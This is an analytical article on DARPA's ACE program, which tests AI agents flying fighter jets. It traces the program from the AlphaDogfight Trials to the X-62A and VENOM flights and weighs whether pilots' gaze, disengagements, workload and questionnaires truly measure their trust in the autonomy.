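SoarTech tested its displays in a headset on the ground, but DARPA planned to use them in flight. As of November 2020, the agency planned to test the agents in three phases: in simulation, on small uncrewed ("subscale") aircraft, and on full-size jets in 2023. In the third phase, a jet would carry both the agents and SoarTech's displays, with a safety pilot on board.

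Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, described the aim as building and maintaining "the custody of trust" through increasingly realistic experiments. The phrase resembles "chain of custody", the record police keep of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. Javorsek presumably meant that a pilot with good reason to trust an agent in one phase should be able to trust it in the next, because someone has recorded what the agent did and what has changed since.

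| | Plan in 2020 and 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Single fights, then team fights | AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, team fights in February 2021 |
| Small uncrewed aircraft | Propeller and jet aircraft in late 2021 | DARPA skipped this phase |
| Full-size jets | L-39 dogfights in late 2023 and 2024 | X-62A flights from December 2022 |
| Agents and trust research on one jet | L-39 | Planned for the X-62A in 2023, with no published results |

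### What each stage could add

Simulation lets researchers repeat a fight thousands of times and give a pilot a deliberately weak agent without endangering anyone. But a pilot in a simulator risks almost nothing, and Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability.

Small aircraft would have exposed the agents to wind, delays between a command and the aircraft's response, and slight errors in sensor position readings. Because nobody would be aboard, researchers could also let an agent follow through on a bad decision, even if the aircraft crashed. In a crewed jet, the safety pilot steps in first, so researchers don't learn whether the agent would have recovered.

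They would have been less useful for studying pilots. The pilot would have stood on the ground, watching a fight that moved much faster than a real one. In a level turn, an aircraft changes direction at the rate

$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{v}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, $n$ is the load on the aircraft in G, and $v$ is its speed. At 5 G, a jet flying at 400 knots takes about 27 seconds to complete a circle, while a small propeller aircraft at 60 knots takes about four. A pilot who spends five seconds assigning a target misses less than a fifth of the jet's circle but more than a whole circle by the small aircraft. How often pilots check on the small aircraft would therefore be a poor guide to how often they would check on a jet.

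Full-size jets add physical danger, although the safety pilot reduces it. They also add G-forces, which can distort both the battle-management score and the heart signals. At 5 G, a 4-kilogram arm feels like it weighs 20 kilograms, so a pilot may press the wrong part of a touchscreen because the arm is heavy, not because the autonomy is distracting.

In a simulation, software can read the opponent's exact position from the computer, but an agent that depends on radar or an infrared camera may lose track of the opponent. The pilot then has to judge whether the agent has located the opponent correctly, as well as whether its maneuvers are sensible.

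### How much trust should carry over?

If an agent wins most of its simulated fights and then does worse in the air, a pilot has to decide how much the simulated record still counts. One statistical approach is to treat each simulated fight as worth some fraction, $w$, of a real one:

$$\text{estimated chance of winning} = \frac{w s + r}{w n + m}$$

Here the agent has won $s$ of $n$ simulated fights and $r$ of $m$ real ones. Suppose it has won 80 of 100 in simulation and 4 of 10 in flight. If a simulated fight counts as much as a real one, the agent's estimated win rate in flight is 76 percent. If a simulated fight counts a tenth as much, the estimate falls to 60 percent, and if it counts for nothing, to 40 percent. A pilot who would win 65 percent of these fights by hand should leave the agent in control in the first case and take over in the other two.

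The right value of $w$ depends on how closely the simulation resembles flight for that agent. Hefron, who managed ACE after Javorsek, said the first X-62A flights showed "some differences" from the simulations but no major problems, according to DARPA. He didn't say how large the differences were, so an outsider can't estimate how much the simulated fights should count.

### The simulated fights

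In the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s. Over three days in August 2020, the agents fought opponents supplied by the government, then each other, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. In his slides, Javorsek calls this proof that AI outperforms humans "in aspects of air combat". That description is fair because it claims only some aspects, and the contest didn't test many others.

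The trials gave the trust researchers a reason to take the agents seriously, but five wins are a small sample. If the fights were independent, one can be 95 percent confident only that the agent's true chance of beating that pilot was above about 55 percent. The trials also did not directly measure trust in the sense that matters for ACE, because the pilot was the agent's opponent and never had to rely on it.

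In the next contest, Scrimmage 1, two simulated F-16s teamed up against one enemy aircraft. This February 2021 contest was closer to the situation ACE wanted pilots to accept. The trials had allowed only guns, but the scrimmage added a missile for more distant targets, The War Zone reported. Javorsek said the new fights let his team check whether agents obeyed restrictions on when they could shoot, which are meant to prevent friendly fire.

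This changes what a pilot has to trust the agent to do. An agent that is very likely to win may still fire when a teammate is in the way, and its win rate doesn't measure that risk. A display like SoarTech's win estimate would also need to indicate the danger to friendly aircraft before a pilot could use it to decide whether to rely on the agent in a team fight.

### From the L-39 to the X-62A

DARPA had arranged for its full-size aircraft before the trials. In July 2020, Calspan announced a four-year, $14.1 million contract to modify up to four L-39s. The company would install its own fly-by-wire system, which moves an aircraft's control surfaces by electronic command, so that an agent could fly the jet directly. Calspan planned to fly from Niagara Falls, New York, in military airspace over Lake Ontario.

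The L-39s would also have carried the experimental cockpit displays. They were therefore the first aircraft on which ACE planned to combine the two halves of its research, by having software control a full-size jet while researchers tried to measure and correct the pilot's trust.

In February 2022, DARPA asked companies to convert two F-16Ds, the two-seat version of the fighter, for autonomy and trust research. Javorsek's slides had already shown an F-16D alongside the L-39 eleven months earlier, so the request didn't necessarily mean that the L-39 plan had failed. An F-16 would have been more realistic, since the L-39 is a trainer that can't sustain such hard turns. It is unclear what became of Calspan's L-39s. When DARPA described the first full-size flights in 2023, it mentioned the L-29 and the X-62A but not the L-39.

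The X-62A was ready sooner. It is a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. Calspan reported that it first flew with its new software on September 20, 2022, after two years of modifications. It kept its original safety systems, which mattered because nobody had a way to certify an aircraft under machine-learning control as safe to fly, as James Valpiani, then head of the school, said in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

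AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, according to CSIAC's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023). ACE shared the flights with an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) program on longer-range combat. Four ACE teams flew agents: EpiSci, physicsAI, Shield AI and APL.

AFRL explained that their opponents existed only in the computer. The G-forces were real, but the agent couldn't collide with its opponent, and a pilot looking out of the canopy wouldn't have seen one. This seriously limits trust research, because a pilot can check on such a fight only by reading a display. The cross-check ratio would have to count time spent looking at that display, and an eye tracker would have to distinguish it from a battle-management display that might be a few inches away.

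### What did skipping the small aircraft cost?

Hefron said that the X-62A let ACE skip the subscale phase and go straight to a full-size aircraft, "saving a year or more". The dates support him, since The War Zone had reported that live dogfights in the L-39 would begin in late 2023, and agents were flying the X-62A in December 2022. The subscale aircraft were also behind schedule by then, as DARPA had planned to fly them in late 2021.

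Skipping them didn't interrupt the trust research, because evaluation pilots were already riding in L-29s well before the software moved to full-size jets.

Skipping the small aircraft probably left the program knowing less about the agents. Small aircraft could have supplied many cheap fights in real air, including fights that ended in crashes, and so improved the estimates of the agents' trustworthiness. There is only one X-62A, and every flight needs a crew. But small aircraft turn so differently from jets that it is doubtful their fights would have predicted a jet's well, so the loss may have been small. The time saved was probably worth more to ACE, provided that the program used some of it to measure pilots' trust with an agent actually in control.

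### The Trust Capstone and the planned X-62A flights

DARPA planned to measure pilots' trust. In late January 2023, about six weeks after the X-62A's December flights, the Test Pilot School hosted the ACE Trust Capstone, which used simulators to "gauge pilot-agent alignment". Trust-calibration flights in the X-62A were to follow later that year.

DARPA doesn't define alignment here. It could mean that the agent chooses maneuvers the pilot would choose, which is close to the appropriateness Lyons and colleagues measured. It could also mean that the pilot relies on the agent when its abilities justify it.

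Going back to simulators after real flights makes sense for calibration, because researchers could compare strong and weak agents there first. They could then take the most informative cases into the air, where they would have far fewer attempts.

The X-62A was well suited to that second step. Engineers could change its agents within minutes, AFRL said, and Valpiani told reporters in Defense One (2024) that they could even switch between versions of the same agent in the air, between fights. Suppose a pilot flies four fights from the same starting position, two with a strong version and two with a weakened one, in random order and without knowing which is which. If the pilot's cross-check ratio has nothing to do with the agent's quality, the two highest ratios will fall on the two weak fights one time in six. For three pilots, the chance that this happens every time is

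$$\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{216}$$

or about 0.5 percent. Twelve fights could therefore give good evidence that pilots check more on a worse agent, as long as the difference between the versions was large enough for a pilot to notice.

Because software is easy to change, it also creates a problem for Javorsek's custody of trust. If a developer updates an agent overnight, a pilot's existing trust is based on the old version. The pilot has no experience with the new version, even if it is better. Researchers would have to record which version each pilot saw and test whether a change was large enough to make the earlier experience misleading.

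As of December 2026, neither DARPA nor the Test Pilot School appears to have published results from the Trust Capstone or from trust-calibration flights in the X-62A, and it is unclear whether the flights took place. One guess is that they were dropped in favor of tests of the agents, because the school had a single aircraft for several programs. Another is that the results exist but are restricted.

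Trust research appears to have continued in other aircraft. The Test Pilot School's Have Fortitude project used L-29s in 2024. The latest published trust result with ACE funding, from Smith and Schnell in January 2026, came from live flights in which the agents' control was only simulated.

### What the full-size flights tested instead

In September 2023, an agent flying the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 in a series of dogfights, but officials kept the win-loss record secret, Breaking Defense reported. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) says the combat tests were continuing that year and describes them as progress toward trusted autonomy, but gives no measurements of pilots' trust.

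Officials may have meant something different by "trust". Valpiani told reporters that trust in ACE was about "compliance", just after he had mentioned the safety and ethical norms that pilots learn. In Lee and See's terms, complying with such norms is part of an agent's trustworthiness, while trust is a person's attitude toward the agent. Engineers can check compliance from flight data without putting sensors on the pilot. It makes sense to test this before letting software fly near another aircraft, but a pilot can still distrust an agent that has never broken a rule.

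The agents also had little experience with imperfect sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose contributors include an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. In its 2024 tests against crewed fighters, human operators locked onto the targets while the agent flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Pilots in those tests therefore did not have to consider whether the agent could find its opponent unaided.

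In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A toward another aircraft. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the interception and the plans to add a radar, but doesn't report any measurements of pilots' trust.

ACE's most ambitious test would have pitted two machine-controlled aircraft against two human-piloted ones over Nevada. Warwick's *DARPA Automates Dogfighting To Develop Pilot Trust In AI In Combat* described it as a possible finale when the program launched. DARPA's 2024 budget request still included a two-against-two fight between full-size aircraft that year, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Seeks Increased Funding For X-Planes In 2024*. But in April 2024, Hefron said that having a human and an AI pilot fight as a team was still a future milestone.

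Converting the F-16s took longer than preparing the X-62A, but a converted F-16 eventually flew. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, more than four years after the request for two F-16Ds. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, a joint program with the Air Force that began under ACE, and ACE contractors built its control equipment. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the modifications began two years before the announcement.

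A pilot in a VENOM jet can change between human and AI control with a switch, so researchers could record disengagements much as Highland and colleagues did in the L-29. DARPA's announcement does not mention anyone doing this yet. Highland has since joined DARPA to run Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, the successor to ACE. The program will use the VENOM jets to test agents in longer-range fights among several aircraft.

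## Did the signals measure trust or something else?

The evidence that ACE could measure pilots' trust still comes mainly from the L-29 flights. Its strength depends on whether disengagements, the cross-check ratio and workload have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure, in this case trust.

A valid measure of trust should change when trust changes and stay roughly the same when only other things change. The second is harder to achieve. Blushing, for example, increases with embarrassment, but also with exercise and alcohol, so a red face is weak evidence of embarrassment.

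One of Javorsek's slides presents the dual operational task, with eye tracking, as a method for studying trust, but lists its purpose as "measure workload distribution". How pilots divide their effort between two tasks depends only partly on how much they trust the autonomy, so it is easy to mistake other influences for trust.

### Other reasons to look outside

Fighter pilots spend years learning to keep an opponent in sight, because otherwise they can't tell where the next attack will come from. They probably keep this habit when software is flying. The evaluation pilots also came from a school that trains people to observe how new aircraft and systems behave. A test pilot who fully expects the agent to win might still watch it closely out of professional curiosity.

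The battle-management task sometimes gives the pilot a reason to look outside. If a friendly aircraft needs help, the pilot has to know whether the jet will soon be free to leave its own fight, and looking may be the quickest way to find out. The eye tracker would count this as time spent checking on the autonomy.

Researchers can allow for habit fairly easily by comparing each pilot with his or her own baseline, because habit should add a similar amount of looking to every comparable fight. Curiosity is harder to allow for because it fades. A pilot might look outside for 25 seconds in the first fight and 10 in the ninth because the agent is no longer new, but growing trust would produce the same decline. To separate the two, researchers could switch to an unfamiliar agent that flies equally well. A temporary rise in looking would then suggest curiosity, although some pilots might also be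 wary of a new agent until they had seen it fly.

### One glance, three explanations

In a hypothetical 20 seconds of a fight, the pilot works on the battle-management display for eight seconds before the jet rolls hard left. The pilot then looks outside for six seconds and returns to the display for the last six. The cross-check ratio is 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43, compared with 0.15 earlier in the fight. At least three explanations fit this record.

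| Why the pilot looked up | What further data should show |
|---|---|
| The roll seemed like a mistake | The pilot's hand moves toward the paddle switch, and the pilot looks for longer when a weaker agent flies |
| The opponent was about to pass close by, and the pilot has learned to keep it in sight | The pilot looks up at the same distance even when a trusted human is choosing the maneuvers |
| The display asked whether the jet could leave the fight to help another aircraft | The look follows the request, and doesn't happen in similar fights without one |

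The third explanation is the easiest to check. The Iowa laboratory's equipment records gaze, button presses and aircraft motion on the same clock. If the battle-management software also logs its requests, an analyst can see whether the pilot looked up after the request or after the roll.

A camera pointed at the pilot's hands would help distinguish distrust from curiosity. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes test pilots riding in a small two-seat airplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. During takeoff, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. Curiosity doesn't easily explain that, but sensible caution about a risky phase of flight could, and the pilot might do the same with any autopilot.

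Habit and distrust are difficult to separate because a close pass is also when a mistake by the agent would be most dangerous. A person moved the controls in the L-29, so researchers could tell the evaluation pilot that the agent was choosing the maneuvers in some fights and the safety pilot in others, while keeping the maneuvers as similar as possible. If the pilot looked outside more in the fights attributed to the agent, the difference would have to come from beliefs about who was making the decisions. This would require misleading pilots about some of the fights, as Wizard of Oz studies already do.

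### Workload without distrust

Hard turns and close passes can raise a pilot's estimated workload whether or not the pilot trusts the agent. Physiological signals in general may also be a poor measure of trust. The US Army researchers Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) left physiological measures of trust out of their study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. An earlier review had found several that were practical for aviation, but all of them reflected arousal, which the researchers considered closer to stress than to trust.

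A driving experiment supports them. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, put 30 people in a simulated car that drove itself at highway speed but couldn't steer around stopped vehicles. Each person drove once with no warnings, once with a voice that announced "Stopped vehicle ahead", and once with a voice that also said whether the driver needed to take control. Meanwhile, the drivers searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os.

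Drivers reported more trust in both sessions with warnings. They also spent about 12 percent of the time looking at the road, down from 18 percent. But their heart rate and heart rate variability didn't change significantly. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the search task kept drivers so busy that their heart rates stayed steady at every level of trust. ACE's evaluation pilots were busy throughout their fights too, so a change in trust might not have shown up in their heart signals.

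Treating workload as a sign of trust also assumes that a pilot who relies on the autonomy has less to do. In the Army study, people who left automation on for longer did better at their tasks but didn't rate their workload as lower. Ranes and colleagues think these participants kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well. Perhaps they did so because they didn't fully trust it, in which case workload would have been a reasonable sign of trust. But the result shows that handing over a task doesn't always make the job feel easier.

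### Leaving the autonomy on, or switching it off

The Army study is most useful for judging whether reliance reveals trust. Seventeen military aviators each completed four five-minute trials at a computer, doing four tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on that task dropped too far.

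The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology before the trials, and another about their trust in this automation after each trial. Those who were more trusting in general also reported more trust in the automation. But neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they handed over a task on their own initiative, or whether they followed a prompt.

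The situation predicted the aviators' behavior much better. They handed over resource management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 cases, but system monitoring in only 24 of 68. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they were busy. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they didn't.

If fighter pilots behave the same way, two of ACE's indicators could contradict each other. An analyst would read an overloaded pilot's high workload as distrust. But the same pilot might leave the autonomy on because there was no time to take over, which would lengthen the time per disengagement and look like trust.

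The comparison isn't exact, because the Army aviators were deciding whether to turn the automation on, and the L-29 pilots whether to take over from autonomy that was already in control. Taking over has more serious consequences in a jet, but both decisions take attention that a busy pilot may not have.

Pilots also switch off automation they trust. Rules for practice dogfights set a minimum altitude and a minimum distance between aircraft. A pilot who sees the jet is about to break one of these limits should take over, even if the agent would almost certainly pass the opponent safely. Researchers can identify many of these cases from altitude and distance data and count them separately.

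Pilots also disengage the software for reasons that don't appear in flight data. In the flights that Wang and colleagues studied, a test pilot sometimes preferred to taxi by hand because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a person would. The engineers thought the software was working as designed, but the pilot was impatient with it. A count of disengagements would make that impatience look like a loss of trust.

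To explain such cases, Wang and colleagues use a model that separates a person's trust from the amount of trust the situation requires. If $T(t)$ is trust at time $t$ and $\theta(t)$ is the threshold, the person takes over when

$$\theta(t) > T(t)$$

If trust and the threshold for relying on the software are both scored from 0 to 1, a pilot whose trust stays at 0.7 would leave the software in control during cruise, where the threshold might be 0.4, but take over for a landing, where it might be 0.8. In a dogfight, the threshold would presumably rise near the ground or during a close pass, so a disengagement shows only that the pilot's trust was below the threshold at that moment.

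The model is helpful, but there is little evidence behind its trust curves. Two pilots and three engineers estimated their own past trust by reviewing videos and flight data from tests between 2021 and 2023. They based these estimates partly on the number and timing of disengagements, so the estimates can't confirm that disengagements reflect trust.

### Trust in the software or in the safety pilot?

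The evaluation pilots also had reason to trust the person in the front seat, who could refuse a dangerous command. For the aircraft to come to harm, the agent would have to choose something dangerous and the safety pilot would have to miss it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{dangerous command}) \times P(\text{safety pilot misses it})$$

In a made-up example, the agent gives a dangerous command in one fight out of 20, and the safety pilot misses one such command in 100. The chance of harm is then one in 2,000 per fight. With an agent four times as dangerous, it is one in 500. A pilot might reasonably concentrate on battle management in both cases, and the cross-check ratio would then barely differ between a fairly safe agent and a reckless one.

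The safety pilot protects the crew from a crash but not from losing the fight, so an evaluation pilot who wants to win still has a reason to watch a weak agent. But because losing a simulated fight has minor consequences, this reason may influence the pilot's gaze less than fear of a collision would without a safety pilot.

Heart signals may not distinguish a pilot's trust in the software from trust in another person. Researchers also look for physiological signs of trust between people. Crowell, Chhan and colleagues analyzed physiological, subjective and behavioral data from soldiers in a combat-vehicle simulator to find possible indicators of trust within a team. If similar signals accompany trust in people and trust in software, an evaluation pilot may have been relaxed because the colleague in the seat ahead had an excellent reputation, not because the pilot trusted the software.

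Even when software moves the controls, an evaluation pilot's ratio may partly reflect trust in the safety pilot, because the X-62A also carries one. Researchers could ask for separate ratings of the agent and the safety pilot, and pair the same agent with different safety pilots on different flights. If an evaluation pilot's ratio changed a lot between safety pilots, it would at least partly measure trust in the crew. Researchers could test cockpit displays the same way, since Taylor warned that a display could lower trust even when the autonomy performs well.

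### How much can nine pilots settle?

Highland and colleagues have a reasonable reply to these objections. They used several signals, and they describe their indicators as "validated by traditional subjective trust measures." Signals with different weaknesses are harder to dismiss when they agree. For example, curiosity might explain a glance, but not why the pilot also took over and later reported low trust. Acceleration affects the heart, but it doesn't make a pilot reach for the paddle switch.

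Nine pilots can provide good evidence of such agreement if nearly all of them show it. Suppose eight of the nine looked outside more in the fights where they reported less trust. If looking outside were unrelated to trust, each pilot would be equally likely to look outside more or less in those fights, and eight or more would show this pattern only about 2 percent of the time.

The indicators could all agree even if none of them responded to trust, because danger could affect them all. In a dangerous fight, pilots have more reason to look outside, their hearts beat faster, and they are more likely to take over to stay within safety limits. They may also give lower trust ratings afterwards because the fight was unpleasant.

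To estimate how much danger explains, researchers could average the results for each of the nine vignettes. Suppose the cross-check ratio ($R$) and reported trust ($T$) have a correlation of −0.6, so that pilots look outside more in fights where they report less trust. A rating of each fight's danger ($D$) correlates 0.7 with the ratio and −0.7 with trust. Danger alone would then produce a correlation of 0.7 × −0.7, or −0.49, between the other two. The partial correlation estimates what is left after accounting for danger:

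$$r_{RT \cdot D} = \frac{r_{RT} - r_{RD}\,r_{TD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RD}^2)(1-r_{TD}^2)}} = \frac{-0.6 + 0.49}{0.51} \approx -0.22$$

The correlation, which was fairly strong before, is now weak. With only nine fights, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.58, so the researchers couldn't tell whether trust mattered a great deal or not at all. Adding pilots would make each fight's average more precise, but narrowing the interval much would require more kinds of fights.

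It would help if pilots rated the danger and their own workload as well as their trust. If the cross-check ratio measures trust, it should correlate more strongly with the trust ratings than with the other two. If it correlated most strongly with the danger ratings, it would be better described as a measure of perceived danger.

Researchers also have to limit how many signals they test. If a team tested 100 variables unrelated to trust, each at the usual 5 percent significance level, about five would still appear related to it. Highland's team proposed only three indicators, which lowers that risk considerably, but each can be calculated in several ways. Choosing the method before seeing the data would guard against chance matches.

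### Are the questionnaires a good standard?

A sensor's agreement with a questionnaire is evidence that the sensor measures trust only if the questionnaire measures trust well. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) describes a field with many competing ideas of trust, and questionnaires "with highly variable validation." *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared established trust scales and found that they measured distinct things. A cross-check ratio might therefore agree with one trust questionnaire and not with another.

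Questionnaires designed for other settings may also fit ACE poorly. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that surveys developed for human teams or ordinary automation may miss what is specific to teams of people and autonomous agents. An item such as "the system is reliable" makes sense for an autopilot that holds altitude. But for an agent in a dogfight, one pilot might take "reliable" to mean that it usually wins, and another that it never does anything dangerous. The first pilot would give a high score to an agent that wins often but flies too close to its opponent, and the second would give it a low one.

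Researchers can reword the items to suit a dogfight, but altering a tested questionnaire's components can easily invalidate it, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examined a widely used trust scale. The new version may be better for pilots, but researchers have to test it again before they can rely on the original's test results.

Pilots' answers can also be inaccurate because people may give answers that make them look good. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, list this problem, called social desirability, among the weaknesses of self-reports. A test pilot might not want to admit being frightened by a turn that the safety pilot handled calmly. The sensors could then be right and the questionnaire wrong, but a researcher who used the questionnaire as the standard would count the disagreement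 as a sensor error.

### When stated trust and behavior disagree

Ranes and colleagues conclude that researchers should move beyond questionnaires toward measures of behavior. This makes sense if the aim is to predict when aviators will use automation, but it doesn't follow that behavior is a better measure of trust. In their study, aviators' behavior depended on the type of task and how busy they were. Under Lee and See's definition, trust is an attitude that only partly determines reliance. An aviator who trusts the automation equally for every task may still hand over only the tasks that need constant attention.

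The study could also have missed a real link between trust and behavior. With 17 people, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation across participants only if its true size is about 0.63 or more. Repeating the trials helps somewhat, but the study could still have missed a moderate link. The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable, so larger differences in reliability might have produced clearer results.

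Petersen's drivers reported almost the same trust in the two sessions with warnings, but waited longer to take control in one of them. On average, they took control 8.0 seconds after a stopped car appeared when they heard only that it was there, and after 9.9 seconds when they also heard what to do. Petersen and colleagues read the longer wait as a sign of more trust, though they acknowledge that for some drivers it may have had little to do with trust.

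The timing of the messages suggests a simpler explanation, that drivers may have relied on the voice to tell them when to act without trusting their own car's driving any more than before. The instruction to take control came about nine seconds after the stopped car appeared, and drivers who received it typically acted about a second later. Drivers also lost points toward a cash prize if they came within 76 meters of a stopped car. Those who received instructions changed lanes at 85 meters on average, about where someone would to get the most time for the letter search without losing points.

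The experiment also complicates the use of the battle-management score as a measure of trust. Drivers who reported more trust found more letters, but mainly in the session where the car told them both what was ahead and what to do. Trust made little difference in the other two sessions. Trust may let drivers look away from the road, but they also need to know what is happening before they can concentrate on something else.

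A pilot could also trust the agent but do badly at battle management because they were unsure where the fight was going. A new display could then improve the pilot's score without changing their trust in the agent. This may explain part of the improvement that Smith and Schnell found with their attention system, although their participants' trust also rose.

Stated trust sometimes matches behavior. Hartzler collected trust ratings during the task and found that trusting behavior was more common when people reported high trust. One plausible reason for the difference from the Army study is timing. The Army aviators gave one set of answers after each trial, covering five minutes and four automated tasks, so an aviator who trusted the automation with tracking but not with communications could not report that difference.

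Pilots can't fill in a 12-item questionnaire during a dogfight, but a single question may be enough. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two established questionnaires with a single question in a medical triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. An experimenter could ask an evaluation pilot for a single trust rating over the intercom just after a close pass, then compare it with where the pilot had been looking in the previous 10 seconds.

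## Would the findings hold for other pilots and aircraft?

Highland and colleagues studied nine pilots from the Test Pilot School, who rode in the jet while the agent maneuvered it in short fights. But the Air Force would eventually want squadron pilots to rely on such software for years, and often to direct it in aircraft other than their own.

These differences could change how much pilots trust the autonomy without changing how trust affects their behavior. A squadron pilot might trust a given agent more than a test pilot does, yet both might look outside more when their trust falls. The cross-check ratio would then still track trust in squadron pilots, but researchers would have to determine again which values indicate too much or too little trust.

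### The test pilot's habit of doubt

Some of the best evidence on how test pilots come to trust software concerns a much simpler system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, rolls the jet level, pulls up at 5 G and hands control back. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with it. The pilots called healthy skepticism an integral part of their training. Eleven of them marked on a graph how their initial and later trust compared with the system's capability. They tended to trust it too little at first, and with experience their trust rose to slightly below the right level.

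If ACE's evaluation pilots had the same habit, their gaze would be a poor standard for judging other pilots' trust. In a hypothetical case, a test pilot and a squadron pilot might both trust the autonomy about the right amount but have different cross-check ratios, 0.4 for the test pilot and 0.25 for the squadron pilot. A display tuned on test pilots would keep prompting the squadron pilot to look up.

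But test pilots may also have reasons to be less skeptical than squadron pilots. Koltai and colleagues warn that their pilots had helped develop and test Auto-GCAS, which may have biased them in its favor. The pilots also said that respect for the engineers had raised their trust before they flew with the system, and most squadron pilots never meet the engineers.

Many of the reasons the pilots gave for trusting Auto-GCAS wouldn't apply to a dogfighting agent. The same case study, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), found that the main reason was its ability to avoid false alarms. Test pilots had flown toward terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit, and engineers used the results to make Auto-GCAS wait until a pilot would no longer find its intervention premature. Pilots also knew its recovery maneuver from their own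 training. An agent that learned to dogfight by trial and error may fly in ways that nobody taught the pilot, and it is in control for the whole fight instead of a few seconds.

### Three years with one system

Squadron pilots began flying with Auto-GCAS after the test pilots had finished with it, and researchers tracked the squadron pilots' trust in it from 2015 to 2018. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) gives the results for F-16 pilots.

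| | Survey responses | Interviews | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The test pilots' good opinion of Auto-GCAS helped, according to Lyons, but some squadrons still flew with the system switched off in the first year.

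The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. If so, about two-thirds of pilots in the third year trusted the system without ever having seen it act on their own jet. Lyons attributes this trust to stories of pilots the system had saved, above all a well-known video of a student pilot's rescue. Pilots also learned more about how the system worked and practiced its maneuver in training.

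The trend may look steeper than it was, because survey responses fell by almost half and pilots who disliked the system may have stopped answering. Still, a change from "moderate at best" to "universal" is large, and a study of a few short fights can't capture a comparable change. ACE's nine pilots were in roughly the same position as the squadrons in year 1. They had little experience with the agent and had heard no stories from colleagues whose lives it had saved.

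Trust in a dogfighting agent probably would not grow as smoothly as trust in Auto-GCAS, because the agent's benefit is harder to see. When Auto-GCAS pulls an unconscious pilot away from the ground, everyone can see that the aircraft would have crashed without it. But a pilot whose agent wins a dogfight may well think that he or she would have won too.

Growing trust also isn't always good. Three of the 15 test pilots expected Auto-GCAS to change how pilots fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower because of it. After three years of uneventful dogfights with a similar agent at the controls, a squadron pilot might barely look up. To tell justified trust from complacency, researchers would need to repeat both the gaze measurements and the tests of the agent over those years.

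### When the pilot's own life is at stake

If autonomy makes a serious mistake in the pilot's own jet, the pilot may die. If it makes the same mistake in an uncrewed aircraft several miles away, the pilot loses a machine and perhaps the mission. The difference affects how much checking is worthwhile even when trust stays the same. Let $p$ be the pilot's estimate of the chance of a serious error, $L$ the loss that a check would prevent, and $c$ the cost of looking away from other work. The pilot should check when

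$$pL > c$$

Suppose that, on a common scale of harm, the burden of a check counts as 1, the loss of a drone as 50, and the loss of the pilot's own jet and life as 5,000. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of a serious error is above 2 percent for the drone, but above only 0.02 percent for the pilot's own jet. A pilot who puts the chance at 1 percent would watch the software closely in their own jet and ignore it in the drone. A cross-check ratio from the L-29 therefore can't serve as a standard for pilots who direct drones.

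Wang and colleagues reviewed about 200 hours of Canadian flight tests that give some idea of how being on board affects trust. The tests were of software that could fly a small airplane by itself, and the crew reconstructed afterwards how much they had trusted it. During cruise, the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot, and the crew's trust slowly rose. They demanded more of the software before they would leave it in control during takeoff, and the most during landing. Any sudden nose-down movement just after takeoff raised the pilot's stress and lowered trust, even if it was safe.

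In some tests the aircraft had to rock back and forth, faster and faster, so that engineers could measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and quicker movements when they flew these tests by hand than when the software flew them, although they knew the software had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feeling of control and the roller-coaster motion explain this. A pilot directing a distant drone would feel none of the motion, so might trust the same software more.

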